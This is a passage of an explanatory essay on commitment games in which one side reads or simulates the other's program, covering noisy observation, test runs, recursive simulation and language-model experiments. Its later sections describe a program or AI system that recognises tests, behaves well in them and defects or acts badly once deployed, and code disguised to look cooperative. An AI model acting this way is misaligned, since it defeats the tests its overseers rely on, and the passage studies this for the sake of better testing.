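Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the fragility results hold only if the follower is completely certain of the leader's move before seeing it. In practice, followers are rarely so sure, because they may have doubts about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. A follower with such doubts gains something from looking, and a leader that expects the follower to look has a reason to commit. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment also regains its value when players tend towards better choices but don't always make the best one.

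In the trust game, suppose again that the reader sees the draw at a cost of 2, and that 5% of read parties defect whatever their incentives, for example because of a bug. If everyone else cooperates, reading is worth 5, which is more than it costs, so the reader reads every time. Everyone else then does best to cooperate, and the reader gets 17. If more than 10% of read parties cooperate whatever their incentives, walking out without reading is no longer the reader's best choice, even if all the others defect.

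Honest parties can even restore trust when the reader sees only the lottery. If half of all read parties always cooperate, the others can mostly submit programs that cooperate 5/6 of the time. The rest of their programs always defect and make up 2% of all programs. The reader reads two thirds of the time and otherwise trusts without reading. On average, the reader gets 8, the honest parties get 20, and the others get 33.3. The reader's profit here comes entirely from the honest parties, and the others can cooperate less reliably only because the reader still expects to meet honest ones.

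## When the reader can misread

A reader that gives up some payoff to inspect a program may still get it wrong, for instance by misunderstanding the code. Occasional errors raise the same problem as a small payoff penalty for reading, because a reader already sure of what the code does has no reason to believe a signal to the contrary.

Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. His result assumes that any signal can follow any move and that the follower always has a single best response. Under these conditions, the equilibria in which neither side randomizes are exactly those of the game in which neither side sees the other's move.

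The commitment game shows why. The reader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When the reader makes no mistakes, the read party commits to R, the reader plays U, and the payoffs are (1, 2). Now suppose the reader's signal shows the wrong move 1% of the time. A reader that is certain the read party plays R treats a signal of L as an error and plays U anyway. The read party can then switch to L and get 3 instead of 2, so playing R with certainty is not an equilibrium.

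It is an equilibrium for the read party to play L with certainty. The reader then attributes any signal of R to noise and plays D, and L is the read party's best move against D. The payoffs are (2, 1), the same as without reading. This holds even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times. Only a reader that never makes mistakes has to take a signal of R as proof that the read party played R.

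### An equilibrium in lotteries

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out lotteries. They show that his game always has an equilibrium in lotteries that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

In the commitment game, let *x* be the probability that the read party plays L, and let ε be the probability that the signal is wrong. The reader sees a correct signal of L with probability *x*(1 − ε) and a wrong one with probability (1 − *x*)ε. If the signal is correct, D earns the reader 2 more than U. If it is wrong, U earns 1 more than D. After a signal of L, the reader is indifferent between U and D when 2*x*(1 − ε) = (1 − *x*)ε, which gives *x* = ε/(2 − ε). With ε at 1%, the read party plays L about 0.5% of the time and R otherwise.

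The reader plays U after a signal of R. After a signal of L, it plays U with a probability *u* that also makes the read party indifferent between R and L. Playing R gives the read party an average of 2(0.99 + 0.01*u*), and playing L gives it 0.99(1 + 2*u*) + 0.03. These are equal when *u* is 0.96/1.96, or about 49%. The read party then averages about 1.99, almost as much as the 2 it gets under perfect reading.

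There is also a third equilibrium, in which the read party rarely commits.

| Read party plays R | Reader plays U after a signal of L | Reader plays U after a signal of R | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 2 | 1 |
| 2% | Never | 51% | 1.96 | 1.01 |
| 99.5% | 49% | Always | 0.995 | 1.99 |

The bottom row closely resembles the equilibrium with a small cost of reading, in which the reader looked at the code half of the time. Here, the reader looks every time but acts on a signal of L only about half of the time. In both cases, the read party plays L just often enough to keep the reader from ignoring the code altogether.

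More noise weakens the commitment gradually and then ends it abruptly.

| Signal is wrong | Read party plays R | Reader plays U after a signal of L | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 49% | 0.995 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 94.7% | 37.5% | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| 25% | 85.7% | Never | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| More than 25% | Never | Never | 2 | 1 |

At a 25% error rate, the reader already acts on every signal, so it can't respond any more strongly. Above that rate, the read party does better with L even against such a reader. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016) computes the equilibria of Bagwell's example and finds the same cutoff, a signal that is right 75% of the time. The cutoffs agree because the leader's payoffs in that example equal the read party's payoffs here plus 3.

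### Which equilibrium to expect

Below the cutoff, the theory allows both (2, 1) and an outcome close to (1, 2). One argument for (2, 1) is its simplicity, since nobody randomises and each side would do worse by acting differently. In the equilibrium with strong commitment, both sides must mix in exact proportions, though neither gains by doing so.

Studies of learning also mostly favour (2, 1). Schlag and Oechsler's *Loss of Commitment?* (1997) compared several models of how a population of players might learn or evolve in Bagwell's example. Only the continuous best-response dynamic always led to the leader's preferred outcome. All the others allowed the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases it was the only long-run result, however small the noise.

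On the other side, van Damme and Hurkens combine two existing theories of how rational players choose among equilibria, and the combined theory selects the equilibrium with strong commitment. This result is only as convincing as the theory, and ordinary refinements don't determine which equilibrium to choose. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) note in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* that requiring sequential equilibrium rules out no equilibria in Bagwell's model. Every signal can occur after every move, so a reader that ignores a surprising signal is still reasoning correctly.

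The best argument for commitment is that a reader is rarely certain. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that doubt about the leader's move can restore the value of commitment when the reader's observation is noisy, just as it can when observation is costly.

In the commitment game, very little doubt about what the read party will play is enough to rule out the outcome without commitment as an equilibrium. With signals that are wrong 1% of the time, the reader does best to believe a signal of R if more than about 2% of read parties play R, and a signal of L if more than about 0.5% play L. Suppose that 3% of read parties always play R and 1% always play L, perhaps because of bugs or unusual aims. The reader then acts on every signal, whatever the other 96% do. They get 1.98 on average from R and 1.02 from L, so they all play R.

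A leader's private information can have a similar effect. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report, Giovanni Maggi (1999) studied leaders who know something about their own payoffs that the follower doesn't. Different types of leader then make different moves, so the signal is informative even if nobody randomises. When the noise is small, every equilibrium is close to the leader's preferred outcome, except possibly over a range where different types make the same move.

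*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the defence of commitment to games with several leaders and followers. Barring coincidental ties in the payoffs, at least one outcome that is credible under perfect observation is the limit of equilibria as the noise becomes small. That outcome may involve players randomising.

### Huck and Müller's experiment

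Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. A leader chose S (the commitment) or C, and a follower received a signal of that choice before making their own. Payoffs are in German marks, with the follower's listed first.

| | Leader plays C | Leader plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays S** | 3.20, 6.40 | 2.40, 4.80 |
| **Follower plays C** | 4.80, 3.20 | 0.80, 1.60 |

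For the leader, this is the commitment game with payoffs on a different scale. Subtracting 1.60 from each of the leader's payoffs and dividing the result by 1.60 gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. The leader's S corresponds to R, and its C corresponds to L.

The signal was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, with 40 students in each group. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. In the groups with noise, the leader put a written choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal on the outside was true. The follower chose before opening the envelope. Because behaviour in the 90% group was still changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 students and ten rounds.

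| Signal is right | Leaders | Committed in first round | Committed in last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| 99% | 20 | 65% | 95% | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 20 | 35% | 70% | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 27% | 82% | 71% |

In the bottom three rows, commitment grew as players gained experience, whereas Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that it would disappear, although the first rounds with 10% noise did look somewhat like his prediction. With a perfect signal, commitment rose to 85% in the second and third rounds and then fell back to 70%, a drop that Huck and Müller attribute mainly to boredom.

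Followers mostly believed the signal. In the sessions with noise, they answered a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases. Across all rounds with noise, they answered a signal of C with S only about one time in seven. The equilibrium with strong commitment predicts that they would do this 49% of the time at 1% noise and 37.5% at 10% noise, so they trusted the signal more than that equilibrium predicts.

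The followers' trust made sense, given how the leaders played. In this game, believing a signal of C is the best response whenever leaders choose C more often than the signal is wrong. In each of the last three rounds of the ten-round session, the same two of the eleven leaders still chose C, explaining that it felt less risky. That is 18% of leaders, while the signal was wrong 10% of the time. These two cautious leaders therefore gave followers a reason to believe the signals, which gave the other leaders a reason to commit.

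Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have converged on van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. There is reasonable evidence that the leaders did, but signals of C were too rare in the final rounds to test well whether the followers did. The results fit equally well with followers who believe the signals they see.

The experiment is good evidence that slight noise doesn't destroy commitment among people who play repeatedly and see the results. It is weaker evidence about programs. A programmer could write a reader that ignores surprising signals, though hardly any of the students ignored them. Two parties that meet only once also can't learn from earlier rounds.

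Another difference is that the errors were drawn from an urn at a rate both sides knew, and the leader could not influence them. A party that writes its own code may be able to make it misleading. In the commitment game, suppose the reader believes its signals and always reads code that plays R correctly. Code that plays L but looks like R with probability *m* earns 1 + 2*m*, while honest code that plays R earns 2. The leader therefore does better with disguised code when *m* is greater than 1/2.

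### Errors that the reader can recognise

Bagwell's argument assumes the reader can't tell a false signal from a true one. If reading sometimes fails but the reader knows when it has failed, commitment can survive without a lottery.

Suppose the reader sees the read party's move with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. When the reader sees the move, R earns the read party 1 more than L. When it sees nothing, its own move can't depend on the read party's, so L earns the read party 1 more than R. On average, R is better by 2*p* − 1, so the read party commits to R whenever reading succeeds more than half of the time, and the outcome is (1, 2). The read party therefore keeps its advantage if the reader gets no signal 1% of the time, but if the reader instead gets a false signal 1% of the time, the equilibrium without commitment is also possible.

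Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer work through a similar case with their two firms, where the leader can produce a normal or a large quantity. The leader commits to the large quantity if the follower sees its choice at least three quarters of the time. It chooses the normal quantity if that share is at most two thirds, and it randomises in between.

Errors of limited size also help the leader. In the market where the price is 12 minus the total quantity, suppose the reader's estimate of the other firm's output is never off by more than 0.1 units. If the read firm produces 6 units, the reader sees a figure between 5.9 and 6.1, so it knows the true quantity is between 5.8 and 6.2. Its best response is then between 2.9 and 3.1 units, so the read firm earns at least 17.4. The read firm would earn 16 without commitment and 18 with perfect reading.

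Greinecker and colleagues prove the general version for Maggi's model, in which firms can choose any quantity up to a limit. If the possible error is small enough, the leader's payoff in every sequential equilibrium is at least close to its full leader payoff. Sequential equilibrium gives this result because some signals are impossible after some moves, so a reader that expects 4 units and sees 6 can't attribute the difference to noise.

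These equilibria must involve randomisation, because Maggi showed that the leader produces the no-commitment quantity in every equilibrium where neither firm randomises. In this market, small bounded errors preserve almost all of the value of commitment, whereas a small fixed cost of looking removes all of it when firms can choose any quantity.

### Misjudging a lottery

A reader can also misjudge a program's probabilities, for example because it has seen only a few test runs. In the commitment game, the read party's best lottery under perfect reading plays L one third of the time, which leaves the reader indifferent between U and D. If the reader overestimates the probability of L at all, it plays D.

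Suppose the reader runs the program nine times and plays D if L comes up more than three times. If the program plays L a third of the time, the reader will play D about 35% of the time, and the read party will average 1.63 instead of 7/3. Always playing R would give it 2. A program that plays L only a tenth of the time gets about 2.08, because it very rarely produces four or more Ls in nine runs.

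*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies leaders whose followers see a limited number of past moves. In one of its examples, the advantage of commitment disappears, mainly because the leader's payoff drops sharply at the best lottery. In a game of pure conflict, sampling errors help the leader, since any mistake by the follower benefits the leader. In the paper's example of such a game, this benefit shrinks exponentially as the number of observations grows.

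### Misreading in the trust game

Parfit's driver can misjudge a face, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she acts on her judgement anyway. Bagwell's argument challenges this assumption. If every traveller paid, the driver would have no reason to leave behind anyone who looked dishonest, and travellers could then stop paying.

With the trust game's payoffs and signals that are wrong 1% of the time, an equilibrium in which both players randomize again preserves most of the gains from perfect reading. The read party defects about 0.2% of the time, and the reader trusts after every good signal and 19% of bad ones. Each player averages about 19.8, against 20 with perfect reading and 0 with none. The equilibrium in which the reader always walks out still exists.

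The business deal can still work if the signal is wrong at most one sixth of the time. Above that error rate, a defector earns more than a cooperator even when the reader trusts only after good signals, because 100 times the error rate is more than 20 times the accuracy.

### Spies and leaks

*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which both players choose their strategies before play starts, and one of them can buy noisy information about the other's choice. The paper describes all the payoffs that can arise in equilibrium.

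In a 1998 working-paper version, Solan and Yariv apply the idea to a chain store that faces a possible competitor. Once the competitor enters, the store would rather accommodate it than fight a price war, so without spying a threat to fight is not credible. When spying is cheap enough, some stores commit to fighting and others to accommodating. Both kinds are necessary because a spy would learn nothing if all stores did the same. In games where each player has two moves, whether equilibria with spying exist depends on the gap between the players' payoffs with and without a leader's commitment.

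Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, replace the spy with the weaker assumption that a player's intentions may leak. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a large penalty *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If each firm believes that the other would respond to a leak by suing too, each expects to gain *r* and lose *p*ε by suing, so neither sues if *p*ε is greater than *r*.

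In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the same reasoning gives 3(1 − ε) for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above one third. Each player needs only a belief about how the other would react, whereas in a program equilibrium it has to know the other's plan.

Halpern and Pass place no limits on these beliefs in their most general result. They find that common belief in rationality, even under hypothetical changes of strategy, then eliminates a strategy only if its best payoff is lower than another strategy's worst payoff. The same test is repeated on the strategies that remain. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives because its best payoff is 2 and the worst payoff from defecting is 0. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma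 and the Traveler's Dilemma. A person who considers defecting may expect the other player to sense their guilt.

With one-way reading, only the side being read has reason to believe its intentions may leak. The reader's intentions don't leak, so it defects in the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma no matter how likely the other side's intentions are to leak. If the side being read expects this, it defects too.

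## Cooperation when only one side can simulate

The simplest way to predict what a program will do is to run it. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the system's code. A second charity that publishes nothing could run this code and learn how much the first will give before deciding its own donations.

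A reader that simulates runs the other side's program, records its move and plays the best response. If the program replies to the reader's move, the reader has to run it once for each move the reader could make. When the two sides divide 10 units, for example, that takes 11 runs, one for each offer from 0 to 10.

The procedure halts whenever the read party's program does, because that program never receives the reader's code and so cannot run the reader in turn. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about games in which only one player simulates. The read party's program can still run forever on its own, so the reader needs a time limit and a default move, such as walking out, if time runs out.

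### Two programs that run each other

If each program starts by running the other, neither ever chooses a move, because each run starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks this loop with a program that randomizes. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running anything. Otherwise, it gives its own code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the resulting move.

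If both players submit this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each run has a chance ε of being the last, so a chain averages 1/ε runs, or 20 when ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players cooperate and get 2.

A player who switches to a program that cooperates with probability *q* gets an average payoff of 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*. This rises with *q* as long as ε is below 2/3, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. With ε at 5%, a program that always defects averages only 0.15, compared with 2 for one that always cooperates.

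Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with nested runs in place of earlier rounds. The same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played once.

Random stopping works less well with three players. Each program that doesn't stop has to run two others, so the number of running programs multiplies by 2(1 − ε) on average at each level. Unless ε is at least one half, the runs may never end. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can all stop at the same level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs that simulate each other and share randomness can support the broad range of outcomes familiar from repeated games. Without shared randomness, such programs can't support everything that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

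In a one-way program game, the reader could submit Oesterheld's program, which would halt after at most one simulation of the other player. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reader does better by defecting, whatever the simulation shows. One-sided simulation therefore supports cooperation only in games where the reader gains by cooperating with a partner it has found to be reliable, such as the trust game and the Stag Hunt.

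### How many runs are enough

The simulating player can learn what a deterministic program will do by running it once on the input it will face in the real encounter. If the program draws a fresh random number before each move, one run gives only a single sample of its possible behavior.

In the trust game, the reader does better by trusting if the program defects less than 1/6 of the time. If the reader runs the program 17 times and it always cooperates, the reader can conclude with 95% confidence that the defection rate is below 1/6. A program that defected exactly 1/6 of the time would cooperate in all 17 runs with probability (5/6)¹⁷, or 4.5%, and a less reliable program would do so less often. Sixteen runs are too few, because the probability is then 5.4%. Allowing one defection raises the number of runs needed for the same confidence to 27.

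The 95% describes the test's error rate, not the chance that a particular program is reliable. If a thousand programs each defected 1/6 of the time, about 45 of them would pass.

A reader that cares only about its average payoff can stop sooner. If it initially believes that every defection rate is equally likely, then after *n* clean runs it expects a defection with probability 1/(*n* + 2). After five clean runs, this probability is 1/7, low enough to make trusting worthwhile. Larger possible losses require more runs. If the reader would lose 2,000 instead of 100 from a defection, trusting would be worthwhile only at a defection rate below about 1%, and the reader would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

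These figures assume a fixed defection rate, but a read party that expects a test can choose its rate accordingly. Suppose the reader trusts the program only if it cooperates in all *n* test runs. A program that cooperates with probability *p* passes with probability *pⁿ* and, if it passes, earns 100 − 80*p* on average. The table shows the read party's best choice of *p* for different values of *n*, ignoring the cost of the runs.

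| Clean runs required | Best rate of cooperation for the read party | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | -15.6 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 or more | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The party whose code is read earns 0.8 more from a trusting reader for each percentage-point drop in its reliability. Each such drop also adds about one percentage point to the chance, in each run, of losing a deal worth 20. That is an expected loss of about 0.2 per run, so four runs cancel the gain.

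The reader does better with this rule than it would by knowing the exact probability and trusting whenever that was in its interest, which would gain it nothing. But like the strict driver's refusal in the hitchhiker case, the rule deters the other party only if that party expects the reader to stick to it, and a reader that saw one defection in a hundred runs would probably still want to trust.

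### When the code shown is not the code that plays

The reader learns nothing from its simulations if the other party then plays with a different program. With a language model, the difference can be small and hard to spot. Kovarik and colleagues suggest viewing such a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. On this view, if a party shares its true weights but later adds a line to the prompt, the reader has simulated the wrong program.

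A read party that hopes to lead also has a reason to solve this problem, because the reader won't adapt to code unless it believes that code will run. One remedy uses a digital fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and that in practice changes whenever the file does. Some processors can calculate the fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key built into the chip, a process called remote attestation. The reader can then compare the signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the copy it tested.

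Attestation requires the reader to trust the maker of the chip. The fingerprint has to cover the prompt and settings as well as the weights, and the check has to take place when the program makes its move, because the program could have changed since an earlier check.

A trusted third party avoids some of this. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob are each willing to give to a non-profit if the other does, but each worries that the other will free-ride. Both submit programs to Cecile, whom they have authorised to donate on their behalf. She runs the programs herself and pays out the amounts they choose, so the code she tests is the same code that determines the donations. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace Cecile. The players would run the simulation jointly, and if either departed from the procedure, nobody would learn anything.

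Showing the true code can also reveal too much, as in the start-up example where the reader could learn a password. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses two countries on the verge of war over territory. One country could let inspectors see how strong its army is, but they would also learn where it is weakest. If each side submits a program whose behavior can depend on the other's program, a country can choose to disclose its secrets only to a program that won't exploit them.

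In a one-way program game, the read party never sees the reader's program, so it can only decide in advance what to leave out of the code it shares. Kovarik and colleagues think that cooperation should often be possible without sharing all of one's code, since a party can keep its bank password private and still show that it has no plans to betray the other.

### When the code is too opaque to understand

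A player who has the other's actual code may still be unable to work out what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. The paper instead uses simulation, which requires only a copy of the program and a computer that can run it.

Checking the opponent's code for superficial signs can be worse than not reading it. Oesterheld tells Filan about a program tournament held in about 2014, in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Filan, who took part in a later tournament with strict limits on program length and running time, found simple text checks better than nothing when there was no time for a proper analysis.

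The player whose code is read can also make its program easier to understand. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each player's strategy as ordinary source code, which another language model can then interpret. A player that wants the reader to adapt to its commitment has good reason to submit code this simple, even if it uses a neural network for everything else.

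### When the program recognises the test

Duclaux and colleagues' warning about testing also applies to the reader's runs, because a program that recognises a run as a test can cooperate in it and then defect in the actual game. They connect this with evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

A program doesn't have to recognize tests perfectly to weaken them. Suppose a cue appears in 90% of real encounters in the trust game but in only 10% of test runs, and the read party's program sometimes defects when the cue appears. Raising the chance of defecting on the cue by one point adds 0.72 to the read party's payoff if the reader trusts it, and reduces it by only 0.02 for each test run. The reader therefore needs 36 test runs without a defection to make full cooperation the read party's best choice, compared with four when the cue is equally common in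 both settings.

| Cue in real encounters | Cue in test runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4 |
| 90% | 45% | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 36 |
| 90% | 1% | 360 |
| 90% | Never | No number is enough |

The reader can improve its position by making the tests look more like real encounters. If it controls the setting of the real encounter, it can also make the encounter look more like a test.

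Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a harder case. A developer must decide whether to deploy an AI system that may be aligned or misaligned with its wishes. The developer gets *G* if the deployed system acts well and -1 if it acts badly. A misaligned system gets *R* from acting badly and -1 from acting well. Both get 0 if the developer doesn't deploy the system, so a misaligned system would rather not be deployed than act well.

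If the system knows when it is in a test, it acts well in every test and badly once deployed, and the tests are worthless. Chen and colleagues let the developer erase the system's memory between tests and make the tests look exactly like the real task. The system then has to act well with the same probability *p* every time. If the developer deploys only after *N* good tests, a misaligned system averages *p*ᴺ(*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*), and its best choice is

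*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

When *R* is 1, a misaligned system passes a single test 25% of the time and three tests about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening effect*. A misaligned system that passes three tests still acts well after deployment with probability 3/8, which they call the *disciplining effect*.

Discipline is more useful when a misaligned system has a lot to gain from deployment. With *R* at 4, such a system will act well up to 80% of the time in order to be deployed. The developer can announce that it will deploy any system that acts well in slightly less than 80% of many tests, and a misaligned system will then do just enough to pass. If *G* is 1, the developer gains about 0.6 on average even from deploying a misaligned system.

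This only works if the developer can commit to its rule. Otherwise, a developer that expected such good behaviour would want to deploy the system whatever the tests showed, and the system would then have no reason to behave well. Screening still works without commitment, and the developer can do about as well as if it could identify misaligned systems and reject them.

The trust game is easier for the tester because the player whose code is read prefers an honest deal to no deal. Chen and colleagues show that a developer who can commit achieves perfect discipline against a system with such preferences. This is consistent with the trust game, where four clean runs were enough.

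They also consider a system that sees imperfect clues about whether it is in a test. Enough tests still screen out nearly all misaligned systems, as long as every clue the system might see also appears in tests with some minimum probability. A clue that appears only in deployment breaks the guarantee, as in the last row of the table.

If the developer can't erase the system's memory, it can choose the number of tests at random, but this also requires commitment. Without commitment, a misaligned system acts badly once the longest possible series of tests is over, so the developer won't deploy at that point unless it was willing to deploy without testing. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier stage.

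Language models can already recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports how well nine frontier models could tell evaluations from real use on an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts. The scores measure how often a model would rank a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real transcript, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

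These scores don't translate directly into a number of runs because they average over all transcripts. To defect safely, a program needs only a few cues that almost never appear in tests, and a model with a moderate score could still have such cues.

Recognising a test also differs from exploiting it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that how well open models detect tests can differ substantially from how much their behaviour changes. But *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work in which models that reasoned explicitly about being tested took fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions.

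*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was in a test. Those statements at least warned the evaluator, but a model may not voice its suspicion. The paper also reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six models could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all of them, so a tester with access to a model's internals may be able to detect the distinction even when the model doesn't mention it.

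Building tests from real use can make them more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Deciding from inside a simulation

An agent that can't tell tests from reality may cooperate even if it makes a new choice each time. In a software version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver predicts the traveller by running four exact copies of it through the whole trip, and drives the real one only if all four pay. When it must decide whether to pay, the traveller can't tell whether it is real or one of the copies.

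Suppose the traveller thinks it is equally likely to be any of the five, four of which are copies. If it is real, refusing to pay gains it 80. If it is a copy, refusing loses the real traveller a lift worth 20. The expected gain and loss from refusing are equal, and with a fifth copy it does better to pay.

This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to pay after the trip, because a copy's choice causes the driver's decision. The argument assumes that the copies care about what happens to the real traveller. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with an older example by Adam Elga, in which simulated copies of a villain called Dr. Evil face torture unless they cooperate. That threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the real world.

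For the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one-way simulation doesn't help, Kovarik and colleagues study a device that simulates both agents together and shows both of them the result. A single simulation isn't enough for cooperation, because agents defect once they have watched it and know that they are real.

In *recursive joint simulation*, the agents watch a simulation of their interaction before they move. The simulated agents do the same, and so on down. Each attempt to start another simulation fails with some probability, such as 1%, so the chain eventually ends. The agents at the bottom move first, and the results pass upwards until the real agents have seen every level. The real agents then move, and only their moves count.

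Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. An agent deciding what to do believes there is a 1% chance that it is real. Defecting would raise its payoff by 1 if it is real, but if it is simulated, defecting would make the agents above it defect and lower the real agent's payoff by 2. Cooperation is therefore stable, and with these payoffs it remains stable until the chance of failure exceeds 2/3.

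Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, in which the probability of another simulation corresponds to the weight on the next round. It therefore allows the same wide range of outcomes, including unfair ones. For instance, one agent could require the other to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. If the agents know the maximum number of simulations, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels from the top level down.

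All of this depends on a simulated program being unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle for software, because a program receives its input as bits, which a simulator can copy. Such a simulation is easy to build in the donation example, where each program receives only a list of numbers and outputs an amount. If the programs had to log into their owners' bank accounts to make the donation, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. The difficulty probably rises sharply as programs interact more with the outside world.

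### Experiments with language models

Language models can now write programs for these games and read the programs that others submit. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (NeurIPS 2025) that evaluated language models in games where every agent could see the others' source code.

In Lin and colleagues' method, a language model receives the other player's current program and writes the best response it can while that program stays fixed. It then revises its code using the payoffs from play and tests of whether the code runs properly. Repeating this for each player produces a series of programs that respond to one another. The method solved several coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a grid-world task in which agents must coordinate their movements.

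Neither study tested one-way access, in which the same side can always read and the other never can. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave both sides access. Each step of Lin and colleagues' method resembles one-way reading, because one program is fixed while the model writes the other, but the roles change. The Prisoner's Dilemma example with partial transparency from Duclaux and colleagues doesn't cover one-way access either, because its two sides are equally transparent.

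Lin and colleagues' choice of games also makes it hard to draw conclusions about one-way reading from their results. In a coordination game, neither side wants to leave a good outcome, so a program that best-responds to fixed code can do well. Running the same language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, with both sides, one side or neither able to read the other's code, would be more informative.
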